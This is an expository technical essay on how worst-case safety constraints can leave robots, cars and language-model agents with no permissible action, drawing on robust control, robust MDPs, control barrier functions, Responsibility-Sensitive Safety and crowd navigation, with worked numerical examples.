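# When Worst-Case Assumptions Leave an AI Agent With No Permissible Action

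## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A car surrounded by other cars on a busy highway can do nothing to rule out a collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua pointed out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that if such a car were allowed to move only when no accident could follow, it would have to stay in the parking lot.

The same difficulty arises wherever engineers require an automated system to be safe in the worst case and not only in the likely one. Robot controllers, self-driving cars, pessimistic learning agents and the filters that check what language models do all use some version of the rule that a system may take an action only if nothing bad can result in any situation worth considering. The rule is useful because it needs no probabilities, and designers often have none they trust. But every available action may lead to something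 bad in at least one of those situations, which leaves the agent with no permissible action. The world keeps changing in the meantime, and the agent still does something, even if it only stands still.

### Agents, constraints and worst cases

An agent, in this literature, is anything that observes its situation and chooses what to do, usually repeatedly. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is a choice available to the agent in that state. A car's actions are steering and braking commands. A language model's action is a string of text, which may be a command to another program. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms from control theory to language-model agents. It also borrows the idea of a constraint, which is a condition that the agent's behaviour must never break. In one of its examples, a shopping assistant must keep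 the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. This constraint applies to the balance itself, regardless of what the assistant writes.

An agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to. The Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, represents this uncertainty by assigning known probabilities to the results of each action. The robust version, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, drops the assumption that those probabilities are known precisely. It replaces them with a set of candidates, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the one that is worst for the agent.

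That family is one example of a worst-case set, meaning the possible worlds, disturbances or behaviours of others against which an action must be safe. Control theorists and optimisation researchers call it the uncertainty set. A world with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as the ordinary one once it is in the set. Somebody has to decide what goes in, and *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) explicitly leaves that choice to the user. In the basic form of the method, the constraints are "hard", which means they must hold for every case in the set.

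With those pieces the central definition is short. Write L(a, w) for the loss if the agent takes action a and the world turns out to be w, W for the worst-case set, and c for the largest loss that the designers will accept. The permissible set in the agent's present state is then

P = { a : L(a, w) ≤ c for every w in W }.

An action belongs to P if its largest loss across all the worlds in W is at most c. Adding a world to W can therefore only remove actions from P, while raising c or giving the agent a new action can only add them.

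The strictest limit allows no risk at all. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) want AI systems to block any plan whose risk of violating someone's rights exceeds a threshold. They set it extremely low but above zero "to avoid paralysis", because practically every action carries some risk. Their threshold limits an estimated risk, whereas c limits a worst-case loss, but the same reasoning applies to c.

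### Soundness, usefulness and the baseline action

A safety check is sound if everything it approves is safe. This guarantee holds only if the check's assumptions are true. Gorissen and colleagues express this in terms of responsibility, saying that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the real data fall inside the chosen set of possible data.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a gate between a language-model agent and its tools that releases an action only if it is safe in every world that the evidence leaves plausible. Akewar and Ranjan calibrated this set of worlds to contain the true one at least 95% of the time, and in simulation the gate released unsafe actions in 2.6% of episodes. When they deliberately left the true world off the list of candidates in about 10% of episodes, the figure rose to 10.1%. Calibration could not fix this,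 because an action could be safe in every remaining world but unsafe in the true one.

Usefulness is how much of the intended task the agent still completes under the constraint. It needs its own term because soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything never approves anything unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want their driving rules to be both sound and useful. By "sound" they mean mainly that the rules match how people interpret the legal duty to take care, and by "useful" they mean that the rules do not make the car so defensive that it blocks traffic.

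The baseline action is the agent's default when no other action has passed the check. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists several baselines from the literature: taking no action, performing no optimisation, and always delegating to a human. For a self-driving car, the baseline may be a manoeuvre that abandons the trip to bring the car to what *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a minimal-risk condition.

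The definition does not guarantee that the baseline is permissible, but some work assumes that it is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI systems, assumes in its proofs that a safe baseline is available in every state. Bajgar and Horenovsky instead propose a system that may default to inaction only where inaction is safe, and can otherwise ask people for help.

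### A server with three possible actions

To illustrate how these terms interact, suppose an agent looks after a server with a known weakness. It can install a patch, restart the machine or do nothing. The agent considers an ordinary world, one in which some software is faulty, and one in which an intruder already controls the machine. Losses run from 0 to 100, and the limit is 50.

| Action | Ordinary world | Faulty-software world | Intruder world | Largest loss, intruder world left out | Largest loss, all worlds |
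|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 10 | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| Restart | 20 | 30 | 92 | 30 | 92 |
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

No action is permissible when the worst-case set includes all three worlds. Even doing nothing fails, because an intruder who already has control does most of the damage anyway. Without the intruder world, all three actions pass, though doing nothing passes only narrowly.

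A single world therefore determines the result, even though the actions' losses in that world differ by at most five points. For this reason, some designers prefer to measure regret, which is an action's loss minus the loss of the best action in the same world.

Raising the limit works poorly here. A limit of 90 permits only doing nothing. Restarting becomes permissible at 92, and patching, which is much the best choice in both of the other worlds, becomes permissible only at 95. An agent told simply to minimize its largest loss would also do nothing, because that action has the smallest worst-case loss.

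### Three reasons for an idle agent

An agent that sits idle may have an empty permissible set, a permissible action that accomplishes nothing, or a good, safe action that it cannot show to be safe. These cases look alike from outside but need different fixes.

The server agent facing all three worlds has an empty set of permissible actions. This often happens because the worst-case set is too broad. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (2021), which presents a method for learning under safety constraints, warns that with too broad a worst-case set, no policy can be guaranteed to meet the constraint unless the constraint is trivial. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for emptiness in a class of linear control systems. When there is a single control input, the safe values form an interval, which can narrow to one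 value and then vanish. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its safe set never becomes empty, but the proof assumes that safe policies are available from the start.

If there really is no permissible action, more reasoning won't find one. Someone has to change the problem by shrinking the worst-case set, raising the limit or adding an action (the server agent might be allowed to disconnect the machine). Otherwise, the agent needs a rule for choosing among forbidden actions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a drone filter with such a rule. The filter considers three speed commands, computes which of them are safe from the worst-case state, and if none is, takes the one that violates the constraint least. In the server example, that rule selects doing nothing, which has a largest loss of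 90.

In other states, every such repair comes too late. Pandya and colleagues define an agent's safe set as the states from which some policy avoids failure forever. Outside this set, the agent will fail whatever it does, and only acting differently earlier could have prevented this.

The parked car's situation is different because it has a permissible action, but that action is worthless. The server agent with its limit raised to 90 is in nearly the same position. Railway planners face this problem with timetables. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) uses the example of a "strictly robust" timetable, which must meet every announced arrival and departure no matter what happens. A railway could do that only by announcing absurdly slow trains, or none. In these cases the safety rule works, but it sacrifices too much usefulness. The remedies reduce that loss by relaxing the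 rule by a stated amount, finding actions that do part of the task, or applying the rule only where a mistake would be serious.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes the last of these approaches. Existing spacecraft software runs procedures that engineers approved before launch, and it enters a safe hold when it meets a situation they don't cover. The paper's simulated lunar rover instead acts on unverified assumptions when it can undo the action, because an error then only wastes time. It takes irreversible actions only after sensors have verified every precondition.

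The rover took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials with accurate observations, whereas a rule that always acted on assumptions led to hazardous actions in 7% of them. Under a rule that verified everything before every action, the median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 times under the sorted rule. In 21 runs with unforeseen or successive faults, the rover finished 20, and the pre-written procedures finished none. These results come from simulations, and the safety result depends on accurate sensors, but they suggest that much of the lost usefulness came from applying a strict standard to actions that did not need it.

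The remaining possibility is a missing certificate, where a useful action is safe but the agent cannot prove it. Sometimes this happens because the method of proof is too weak. Many robot safety filters approve a move only if the robot could afterwards switch to a known backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, and stay safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, observe that such a filter may override the robot's own plan even when continuing with it would have been safe. A better method of proof helps without reducing safety. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares three fallbacks for a simple moving vehicle, one that stops and two that swerve in opposite directions. Each can be used to certify some states that the others cannot, so a filter that checks all three can approve more moves.

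At other times the evidence is too thin. Akewar and Ranjan describe an agent whose task is to delete temporary files and then send a completion note. Its memory lists the folder as disposable and the recipient as approved, but the folder may since have become shared, and the address may be out of date or planted. Deleting is unsafe if the folder has changed, and sending is unsafe if the address is bad. Neither action is safe in every world, so no proposed action is permissible here either. Unlike in the server case, however, no single world rules out every action. The two doubtful worlds rule out different actions, and an easy check of the folder's ownership or of the address book can eliminate one of those worlds without lowering the standard.

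In their simulation, the gate fell back on inaction in 52.8% of episodes without such checks, and the agent completed 44.7% of tasks. With at most two checks per episode, the agent completed 97.4% of tasks, and the rate of unsafe actions rose only from 2.5% to 2.6%. Almost all of the inaction had come from uncertainty that the agent could resolve. The simulation's design favours that result, since each episode had only three to six candidate worlds and the checks never gave a wrong answer. Real agents will also face uncertainty that no check can resolve. For those cases, Akewar and Ranjan distinguish between deferring when evidence may arrive later, escalating when the agent lacks authority, and abstaining when no safe action seems achievable.

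An agent can sometimes establish why it is stuck. One of the lunar rover's jobs is to pull a module out of a live power unit, which permanently ruins the connector and so needs permission from Earth. Getting an answer takes about 308 seconds, and at the simulated site Earth sets 925 seconds after the start, so a request sent later than about 616 seconds in cannot be answered in time. The rover then stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold, which names the blocked action and includes a proof that no sound policy relying on the same verified knowledge could carry it out during the rest of the mission. An ordinary halt shows only that the pre-written procedures have run out.

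The equivalent step for the server agent would be to look for traces of the intruder before changing anything. If the search reliably ruled out the intruder, all three actions would be permissible again at the original limit of 50, but if it found the intruder, they would all remain forbidden and the agent would need an action that is not in the table.

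## How the permissible set shrinks to nothing in robust control

The server agent had one decision to make, but a robot or an aircraft makes many each second, and each action affects which actions will be safe next. An action that does no harm itself may still be impermissible because, in some possible world, it leads to a state where no action is safe.

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work under every disturbance in a stated set. Engineers usually analyse it as a repeated game in which the controller moves first and an imaginary adversary answers with the worst disturbance in the set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed this idea for robust Markov decision processes. If V_t(s) is the highest expected reward that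 the controller can guarantee from state s at step t onwards, then

V_t(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a), of E_p[ r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′) ].

P(s, a) is the set of candidate probabilities for action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E_p is the average under p. The calculation runs backwards from the last step.

Planning for the worst case in this way doesn't have to sacrifice much reward. In Iyengar's simulations, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar attributes this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states.

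A controller that only maximizes its worst-case reward also never runs out of options. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, proves that an optimal robust policy always exists, however poor its guarantee. The permissible set can become empty only when designers add a limit that the guarantee must meet.

### Which states a controller can keep safe forever

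The strictest such limit says that the system must never enter a forbidden state. To find out where a controller can meet it, engineers start with the set S_0 of all states that are not forbidden, and then go through it repeatedly. Each pass keeps a state only if some action leads back into the current set whatever the adversary does:

S_{k+1} = { x in S_k : for some action u, f(x, u, w) is in S_k for every w in W }.

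Here f(x, u, w) is the state that follows x under action u and disturbance w, and W is the worst-case set of disturbances. States removed in one pass count as forbidden in the next, so more states may drop out. When a pass removes nothing, the controller can stay safe forever from every state that remains. Control theorists call these states the viability kernel, and computer scientists, who study the same problem as a "safety game", call them the winning region. An action is permissible if it keeps the system inside this region under every disturbance in W.

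Enlarging W directly removes actions, as in the one-step case, and also shrinks the set that the remaining actions have to reach. A state excluded under a smaller W stays excluded under a larger one, because an action that reaches a smaller set under more disturbances also reaches the larger set under fewer.

A small example shows how abruptly the permissible set can become empty. An agent stands on a track with integer positions from −2 to 2 and must not leave it. At each step it moves by −1, 0 or 1, and then the adversary pushes it by up to d positions in either direction. The table gives the number of permissible actions at each position.

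| Position | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2, first pass | d = 2, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

With d = 1, every position is safe. An agent at the edge must step inwards, and the worst push only returns it to the edge. With d = 2, the agent must reach position 0 before the push arrives, so only −1, 0 and 1 remain after the first pass. In the second pass, the agent must stay within those three positions, but a push of 2 from position 0 moves it to an edge, so no positions remain.

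The number of safe positions therefore drops from five to zero when d rises by one. It was also five at d = 0, so tracking it would not have revealed that the drop was coming. The number of permissible actions is a better indicator because it had already fallen from 13 to 9 before the drop.

A longer track would give the agent more guaranteed safe steps, but not permanent safety. When d = 2, the adversary can push the agent outwards at every step by one more position than the agent can recover. On a track from −10 to 10, each pass removes one position at either end until three are left, and the tenth pass removes those. A position survives k passes exactly when the agent can guarantee k more safe steps from it, so an agent in the middle has nine. Permanent safety depends on whether the agent's strongest correction is at least as large as the strongest push.

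### An adversary that chooses afresh in every state

On the track, a hard push at one step does not limit the push at the next. Researchers call this independence rectangularity. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) distinguishes two forms. In the stronger form, the adversary picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, and in the weaker one, separately for each state. In both forms, the worst-case set contains every combination of a bad case in one state with a bad case in another, including combinations that could not occur in reality.

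An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows what this can cost. An agent will find itself in one of two rooms with equal probability, and the payoffs in both depend on an unknown number p between 0 and 1. In the first room its best action pays 1 − p on average. In the second it can take nothing or accept a gamble worth 2p − 1. Suppose it always takes the best action in the first room and tosses a fair coin in the second to decide whether to gamble. Its average payoff is then

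½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is, because a p that hurts it in one room helps it in the other. A rectangular adversary can set p to 1 in the first room and to 0 in the second. The agent can then guarantee only zero. If the designers required an average payoff of at least 0.1, the agent would have a permissible policy when the rooms share one p and none when they do not.

In a stranger case from Iyengar, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one in three whatever the mixture. But a rectangular adversary can use one mixture for the announcement and another for the final colour. If the first mixture has no blue balls and the second no green ones, the chance of red falls to one in nine, and if the order is reversed, red becomes certain.

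The adversary may also change its choice whenever the system returns to the same state. Consider an agent with two buttons, one of which leads to a reward. If the wiring is fixed, the agent can find the right button with a single press. If the adversary can rewire the buttons before every press, the agent can guarantee no better than even odds each time. Iyengar suggests the choice between these models should depend on how fast conditions change. Delays on a road may well have changed by the time a driver returns to it, whereas a data network sends its next packet long before conditions change.

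Researchers accept rectangularity mainly because the calculations are hard without it. The backward calculation goes state by state, so it works only if the adversary can also choose state by state. Grand-Clément shows that, for general worst-case sets, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

It is less clear how much pessimism this convenience adds. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the realistic set to a ball and the smallest rectangular set around it to a box. The ratio of the box's volume to the ball's can grow exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and one uncertain quantity in each, the ball fills about 0.25% of the box, and most of the rest lies near the corners, where many quantities take bad values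 at once.

Volume is an imperfect guide, however, because the guarantee depends only on the worst point in the set. Grand-Clément describes a class of coupled sets in which a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities. If rewards do not depend on the next state, replacing such a set with its rectangular enlargement does not change the worst-case value of any stationary policy (one that looks only at the current state). To know how much rectangularity weakens the guarantee, designers would have to compute it for both sets, and they often cannot compute it for the coupled one.

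A compromise is to limit how many deviations from expected behaviour the agent must guard against. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, observe that the parameters of all states rarely take their worst values at once. They let any state deviate, but allow at most D deviations in total. If 100 states each deviate independently with probability 1%, their formula implies at least a 99% probability that no more than five deviate. A rectangular set would guard against all 100 deviating together.

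The same limit gives the agent safe positions on the short track. Suppose the adversary may push only once, by up to 2. The positions −1, 0 and 1 are then safe forever, because the agent can go to the centre and wait, and a single push of 2 cannot carry it off the track from there. If the adversary has two pushes, no position is safe, because the first can send the agent to an edge and the second can push it off before it returns to the centre.

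Someone has to justify the limit D, and a value that suits a short task may be too optimistic for a machine that runs for years. The easily solved version of the method also requires the agent to notice each deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues think this is reasonable when deviations are easy to notice, as with a storm on a helicopter's route.

### How the problem appears in working controllers

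Most controllers search for a safe action only in the current state, because computing the whole viability kernel is impractical when there are many state variables. They detect that no safe action exists only when this search fails.

A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The robust version accepts a plan only if it meets the constraints under every sequence of disturbances. If the plan is a fixed list of actions, uncertainty grows with each step. On the track with d = 1, the pushes over three steps can add up to 3 in either direction, so the agent could end at any of seven positions, but the track has only five. No fixed three-step plan is therefore acceptable from any starting position, although every position is safe for an agent that reacts to each push. Robots that predict pedestrians' movements without allowing for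 reactions can fail in a similar way, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Control engineers often avoid such failures by planning rules for responding to disturbances instead of fixed actions.

The opposite mistake is to look too few steps ahead. With d = 2, a controller that checks only the next step finds an acceptable action at position 0, but a push of 2 then leaves it with none. A controller has recursive feasibility if solving its planning problem now guarantees that it can also solve the next one. A standard way to get this property is to require each plan to end in a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. This requirement can itself leave the controller without a plan if the set is small or hard to reach.

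In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, engineers may add a shield that blocks any action that could take the agent out of the winning region. The short track with d = 2 has no winning region, so a shield would have to block every action, even if no real push ever exceeded 1.

Control barrier functions use a safety margin h(x) instead of long plans. The margin is positive or zero in safe states. A safety filter changes the controller's intended command as little as possible while limiting how fast the margin can shrink, and this limit falls to zero as the margin does. In a given state, the constraint usually takes the form a · u ≥ b, where u is the vector of actuator commands, a measures how strongly each command raises the margin, and b is the total effect the actuators must supply.

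Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for whether a permissible command exists when there is one such rule and each actuator has its own limits. They set every actuator to the limit that helps most and add up the effects:

M = Σ max{ a_i u_min,i , a_i u_max,i }.

A permissible command exists if and only if b ≤ M. Suppose an aircraft has two control surfaces with commands from −1 to 1, and a = (2, 1). Then M = 3, so the filter can meet a requirement of 2.5 but not one of 3.5. If both surfaces are at 0 and can move by only 0.5 before the next update, M drops to 1.5, and the filter can no longer meet the requirement of 2.5. The permissible set is then empty because the actuators are slow, even though nothing outside the aircraft has changed.

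A general-purpose solver may fail in such a state without showing whether the problem has no solution or the solver didn't find one. The procedure of Autenrieb and colleagues distinguishes between verified safe commands, proven infeasibility and cases that rounding errors leave unresolved. It also finishes within a fixed number of steps, which matters in a controller with a deadline. They stress that passing the test in one state does not ensure that the system can pass it in later ones.

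Powerful actuators don't guarantee a permissible command either, because in some states they have no immediate effect on the margin. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) examines an object with position x₁ and velocity x₂, whose acceleration the controller can set without limit. The object must stay outside an ellipse, with the margin h = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1. Wherever x₁ = 2x₂, changing the acceleration has no immediate effect on h. At those points, the object's own motion changes h at a rate of 3x₂², which is never negative, so the filter has a permissible command everywhere outside the ellipse. If the motion had reduced the margin fast enough there, no amount of force could have satisfied the rule.

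Rules can also conflict. One barrier may require a command of at least 0.4 while another requires a command of at most 0.2. Each passes the single-rule test, but no command satisfies both.

### Proofs that assume a safe action exists

Many safety guarantees assume that the permissible set never becomes empty. In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. The robot learns skills from recorded examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, then chooses among them. Their proof that some range of these skills is entirely safe assumes that a safe action is always available.

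The experiments used a wider range, accepting up to 15% unsafe actions to keep the robot useful. During 50,000 training steps on each of six test tasks, the average number of safety violations ranged from 7 to 1,707. The method had fewer violations and succeeded more often than the alternatives tested, but the zero-violation proof does not cover the version that produced those results.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, state the condition more openly. They call the states that the backward passes remove "irrecoverable". A car is in such a state when it has not reached a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. The agent has to predict these states without being given a list, on the assumption that a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps.

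Their agent predicts a set of possible next states for each action and values the action by the worst of them. The theorem assumes that this set contains the true next state and that a violation carries a large enough penalty. Under these assumptions, the agent's preferred action is safe if at least one action has a worst-case value no lower than that of receiving the lowest ordinary reward forever. If no action reaches that value, the theorem gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen far from the agent's past experience, where the set may have to be very wide to contain the true next state.

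They also dropped the worst-case calculation from the version they tested. Averaging across several learned models worked better, and they say this is probably because taking the minimum was "overly conservative and harmed exploration".

These assumptions are reasonable when engineers can check them, as they can for a machine with a reliable brake and a well-understood environment. But the theorem covers only the easier part of the problem. The engineers still have to show that a safe action exists and decide what the machine should do if they are wrong.

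### What controllers do when no safe action remains

One common answer is to switch to a backup controller. Recovery RL, which Thomas and colleagues compared with their own method, learns its backup from experience and switches to it when a second learned model predicts danger. The switch has to happen while the system is still inside the viability kernel, because no backup can preserve safety from outside it. On the short track with d = 2, no backup would work from any position.

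Another option is to soften the constraint with a slack variable s ≥ 0, which measures how far the controller falls short. The rule a · u ≥ b becomes a · u ≥ b − s, and the controller's objective includes a penalty that rises with s. In the aircraft example with M = 3 and a requirement of 3.5, s must be at least 0.5, and a heavy penalty holds it at 0.5 by driving both surfaces to their limits. The guarantee no longer holds, but this need not cause an immediate accident, since the rule limits how fast the margin shrinks and some margin may be left.

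Slack can also weaken a constraint that the controller could have met in full. Suppose an actuator's intended command is 0, the rule requires u ≥ 1, and the filter minimizes ½u² + ½ρs², where s is the slack and ρ is the penalty weight. With ρ = 9, the filter chooses u = 0.9 and s = 0.1, even if the actuator could supply 1. A larger ρ reduces the shortfall but never removes it. An exact feasibility test like that of Autenrieb and colleagues can prevent this, because the controller can enforce the hard rule whenever the test passes and add slack only when it fails.

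A controller can also try to stay safe for as long as possible by moving towards the states that survive the most passes. On the long track with d = 2, this sends the agent towards the middle, where it is guaranteed nine safe steps. It may last much longer, because real pushes are rarely all at worst-case strength and in the same direction.

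## Assumptions about other people on roads and in crowds

On the short track, an imaginary adversary pushed the agent. A car or a delivery robot shares its space with people, who usually want to avoid a collision too. Designers can therefore exclude from the worst-case set many actions that people are physically able to take. They have to decide how many to exclude, knowing that someone will occasionally take one of them anyway.

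### Reasonable worst cases on the road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car surrounded by other cars has no such action, and cars are surrounded like this on every highway with more than two lanes. Human drivers cope by making reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. The "duty of care" in tort law likewise requires only that people take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others, and court cases and custom gradually settle what counts as reasonable.

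Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model turns one interpretation of this duty into formulas. It starts from five rules. A driver must not hit a car from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not simply take the right of way, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another. The last rule prevents a car from driving into a crash merely because someone else would be to blame. A car that follows the model should never cause an accident, but others may still crash into it.

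Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say an interpretation of the law has to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. By "sound" they mean true to how people interpret the law, so a car can obey a sound rule and still be in an accident. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the word in a sense closer to the usual one, calling the model "more sound" when its assumptions fail in fewer cases.

The paper's example of an interpretation that is not useful is that a careful driver must never affect anybody else. Under this interpretation, a car could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody would have to adjust, and in heavy traffic it would block the road while it waited for one.

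The third requirement is that engineers can prove that a car follows the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof because they consider it impractical to show safety with road statistics. Human driving causes about one death per million hours. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it roughly 30 billion miles and start again after any change to the software.

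### How far to stay behind the car in front

The model's simplest formula gives the distance that a car must keep from the one ahead. In the worst case that the model allows, the front car suddenly brakes at its assumed maximum, B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may be accelerating at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b, the least braking it guarantees. If the cars start at speeds v_f and v_r, the front car stops after

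v_f² / 2B,

and the rear car stops after

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b.

The model assumes b is smaller than B, so once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so it is enough to check that some distance remains when both cars have stopped. The required gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative.

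Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. It needs up to 30 + 1 + 128 = 159 m to stop. The required gap depends on how hard the front car might brake.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Its stopping distance | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 84 m | about 1,210 |
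| 8 m/s² | about 56 m | about 103 m | about 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 0 m | 159 m | about 660 |

The figures in the last column hold if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap. At 30 m/s, 108,000 m of traffic passes a point in an hour, and each car takes up its own length plus the gap.

Assuming that cars can brake without limit means treating every moving car as though it were standing still. The rear car can still drive, so it has permissible actions, but the lane carries little more than half as many cars as it would if braking were assumed to be limited to 6 m/s².

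The model also ensures that a car always has a permissible action. When the gap becomes too small, the car must not exceed the acceleration limit during its response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the one in front, as long as the front car stays within the assumed limits and does not reverse. This is the same kind of property as recursive feasibility in a controller.

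A car can respond to several nearby cars without conflict, because each of them only sets an upper limit on its acceleration, and it can obey the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change to the rules would allow conflicts. If a driver also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the driver might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### When a driver exceeds the assumed limit

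Suppose the rear car keeps an 84 m gap because its designers assumed the front car would brake at no more than 6 m/s², but the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If everything else also goes as badly as the model allows, the rear car accelerates before braking at only the guaranteed 4 m/s², and it hits the stationary front car at about 12 m/s. If it holds its speed instead of accelerating, it hits at about 4 m/s. If it accelerates but then brakes at 4.7 m/s², it stops in time. Breaking one assumption therefore removes the guarantee but does not always cause a crash, because the formula adds together several bad cases that rarely coincide.

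RSS holds a driver responsible for failing to respond properly to a dangerous gap. A rear driver who responded properly would not be to blame for this crash, but being blameless would not make the people in either car safer.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, because the limits determine what every driver may assume about the others. A good reason not to leave the choice to manufacturers is that a company that assumes gentler braking can sell a car that makes better progress, while the people in the car ahead share the added risk without having agreed to it. Regulators could also set different limits for wet or icy roads.

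Robotic cars can recover some of the lost capacity without more favourable assumptions about other people, because they usually respond faster than human drivers and can brake more effectively. If the rear car in the example guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, it could allow for a front car braking at 8 m/s² with a gap of 60 m, and the lane could carry about 1,660 cars per hour. Its designers would then need to show that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² whenever the car relies on that value.

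### Why robots freeze in crowds

People in a cafeteria or a station have no lanes and few fixed rules about who goes first. A robot there usually predicts where each person will walk and plans a path around the predictions. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this approach leads to the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

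The most obvious cause is growing uncertainty about where people will be. Suppose two people 3 m apart walk towards a robot, and each may drift sideways at up to 0.6 m/s. The region where each person might be widens by 0.6 m on either side every second. After 2.5 seconds the two regions meet, and a planner that must stay out of both can no longer find a path between them. In a crowd, such regions soon cover every route.

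Planning for the worst case makes the regions even wider. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a tradeoff between worst-case planning and planning around predictions. Worst-case planning needs no accurate predictions as long as its assumed bounds hold, but it is a known cause of robots freezing in dense crowds. Planning around predictions lets the robot move more efficiently, but the robot may collide with someone whose behavior the predictor did not cover.

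### Whether perfect prediction would be enough

Much early research tried to improve predictions, which would narrow the regions. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions could not solve the problem. Trautman (2013) gives the full argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

A large enough crowd blocks every route even for a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk, because the floor area is fixed and each additional person's path leaves less free space. Uncertainty about those paths only increases the area the robot must avoid, so the robot still cannot get through.

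Even a small crowd can block a robot's path. If a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, a planner that knows their paths perfectly will still find no gap. The planner has to send the robot around them or stop it, although the people might well have moved apart to let it pass.

This argument applies only above some density of people, below which Trautman accepts that better prediction is enough. Its "perfect" prediction covers only the paths that people would follow if the robot's movements did not affect them. A robot that could also predict how each person would react to each possible route would find the gap in the row. The argument therefore shows that more accuracy cannot make up for leaving out people's reactions. The lane-change rule that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected has the same flaw, since it requires a gap that exists without anyone making room.

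Designers could instead assume that everyone will get out of the robot's way. Trautman rejects this too, because it would produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot. The alternative is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths together. Trautman's model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment,

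1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at 3h. Combinations in which everybody shifts a little thus become more likely than ones in which people collide.

The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own, observes the crowd and repeats the calculation. If someone keeps walking straight at it, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation that this person will yield, and the robot goes around.

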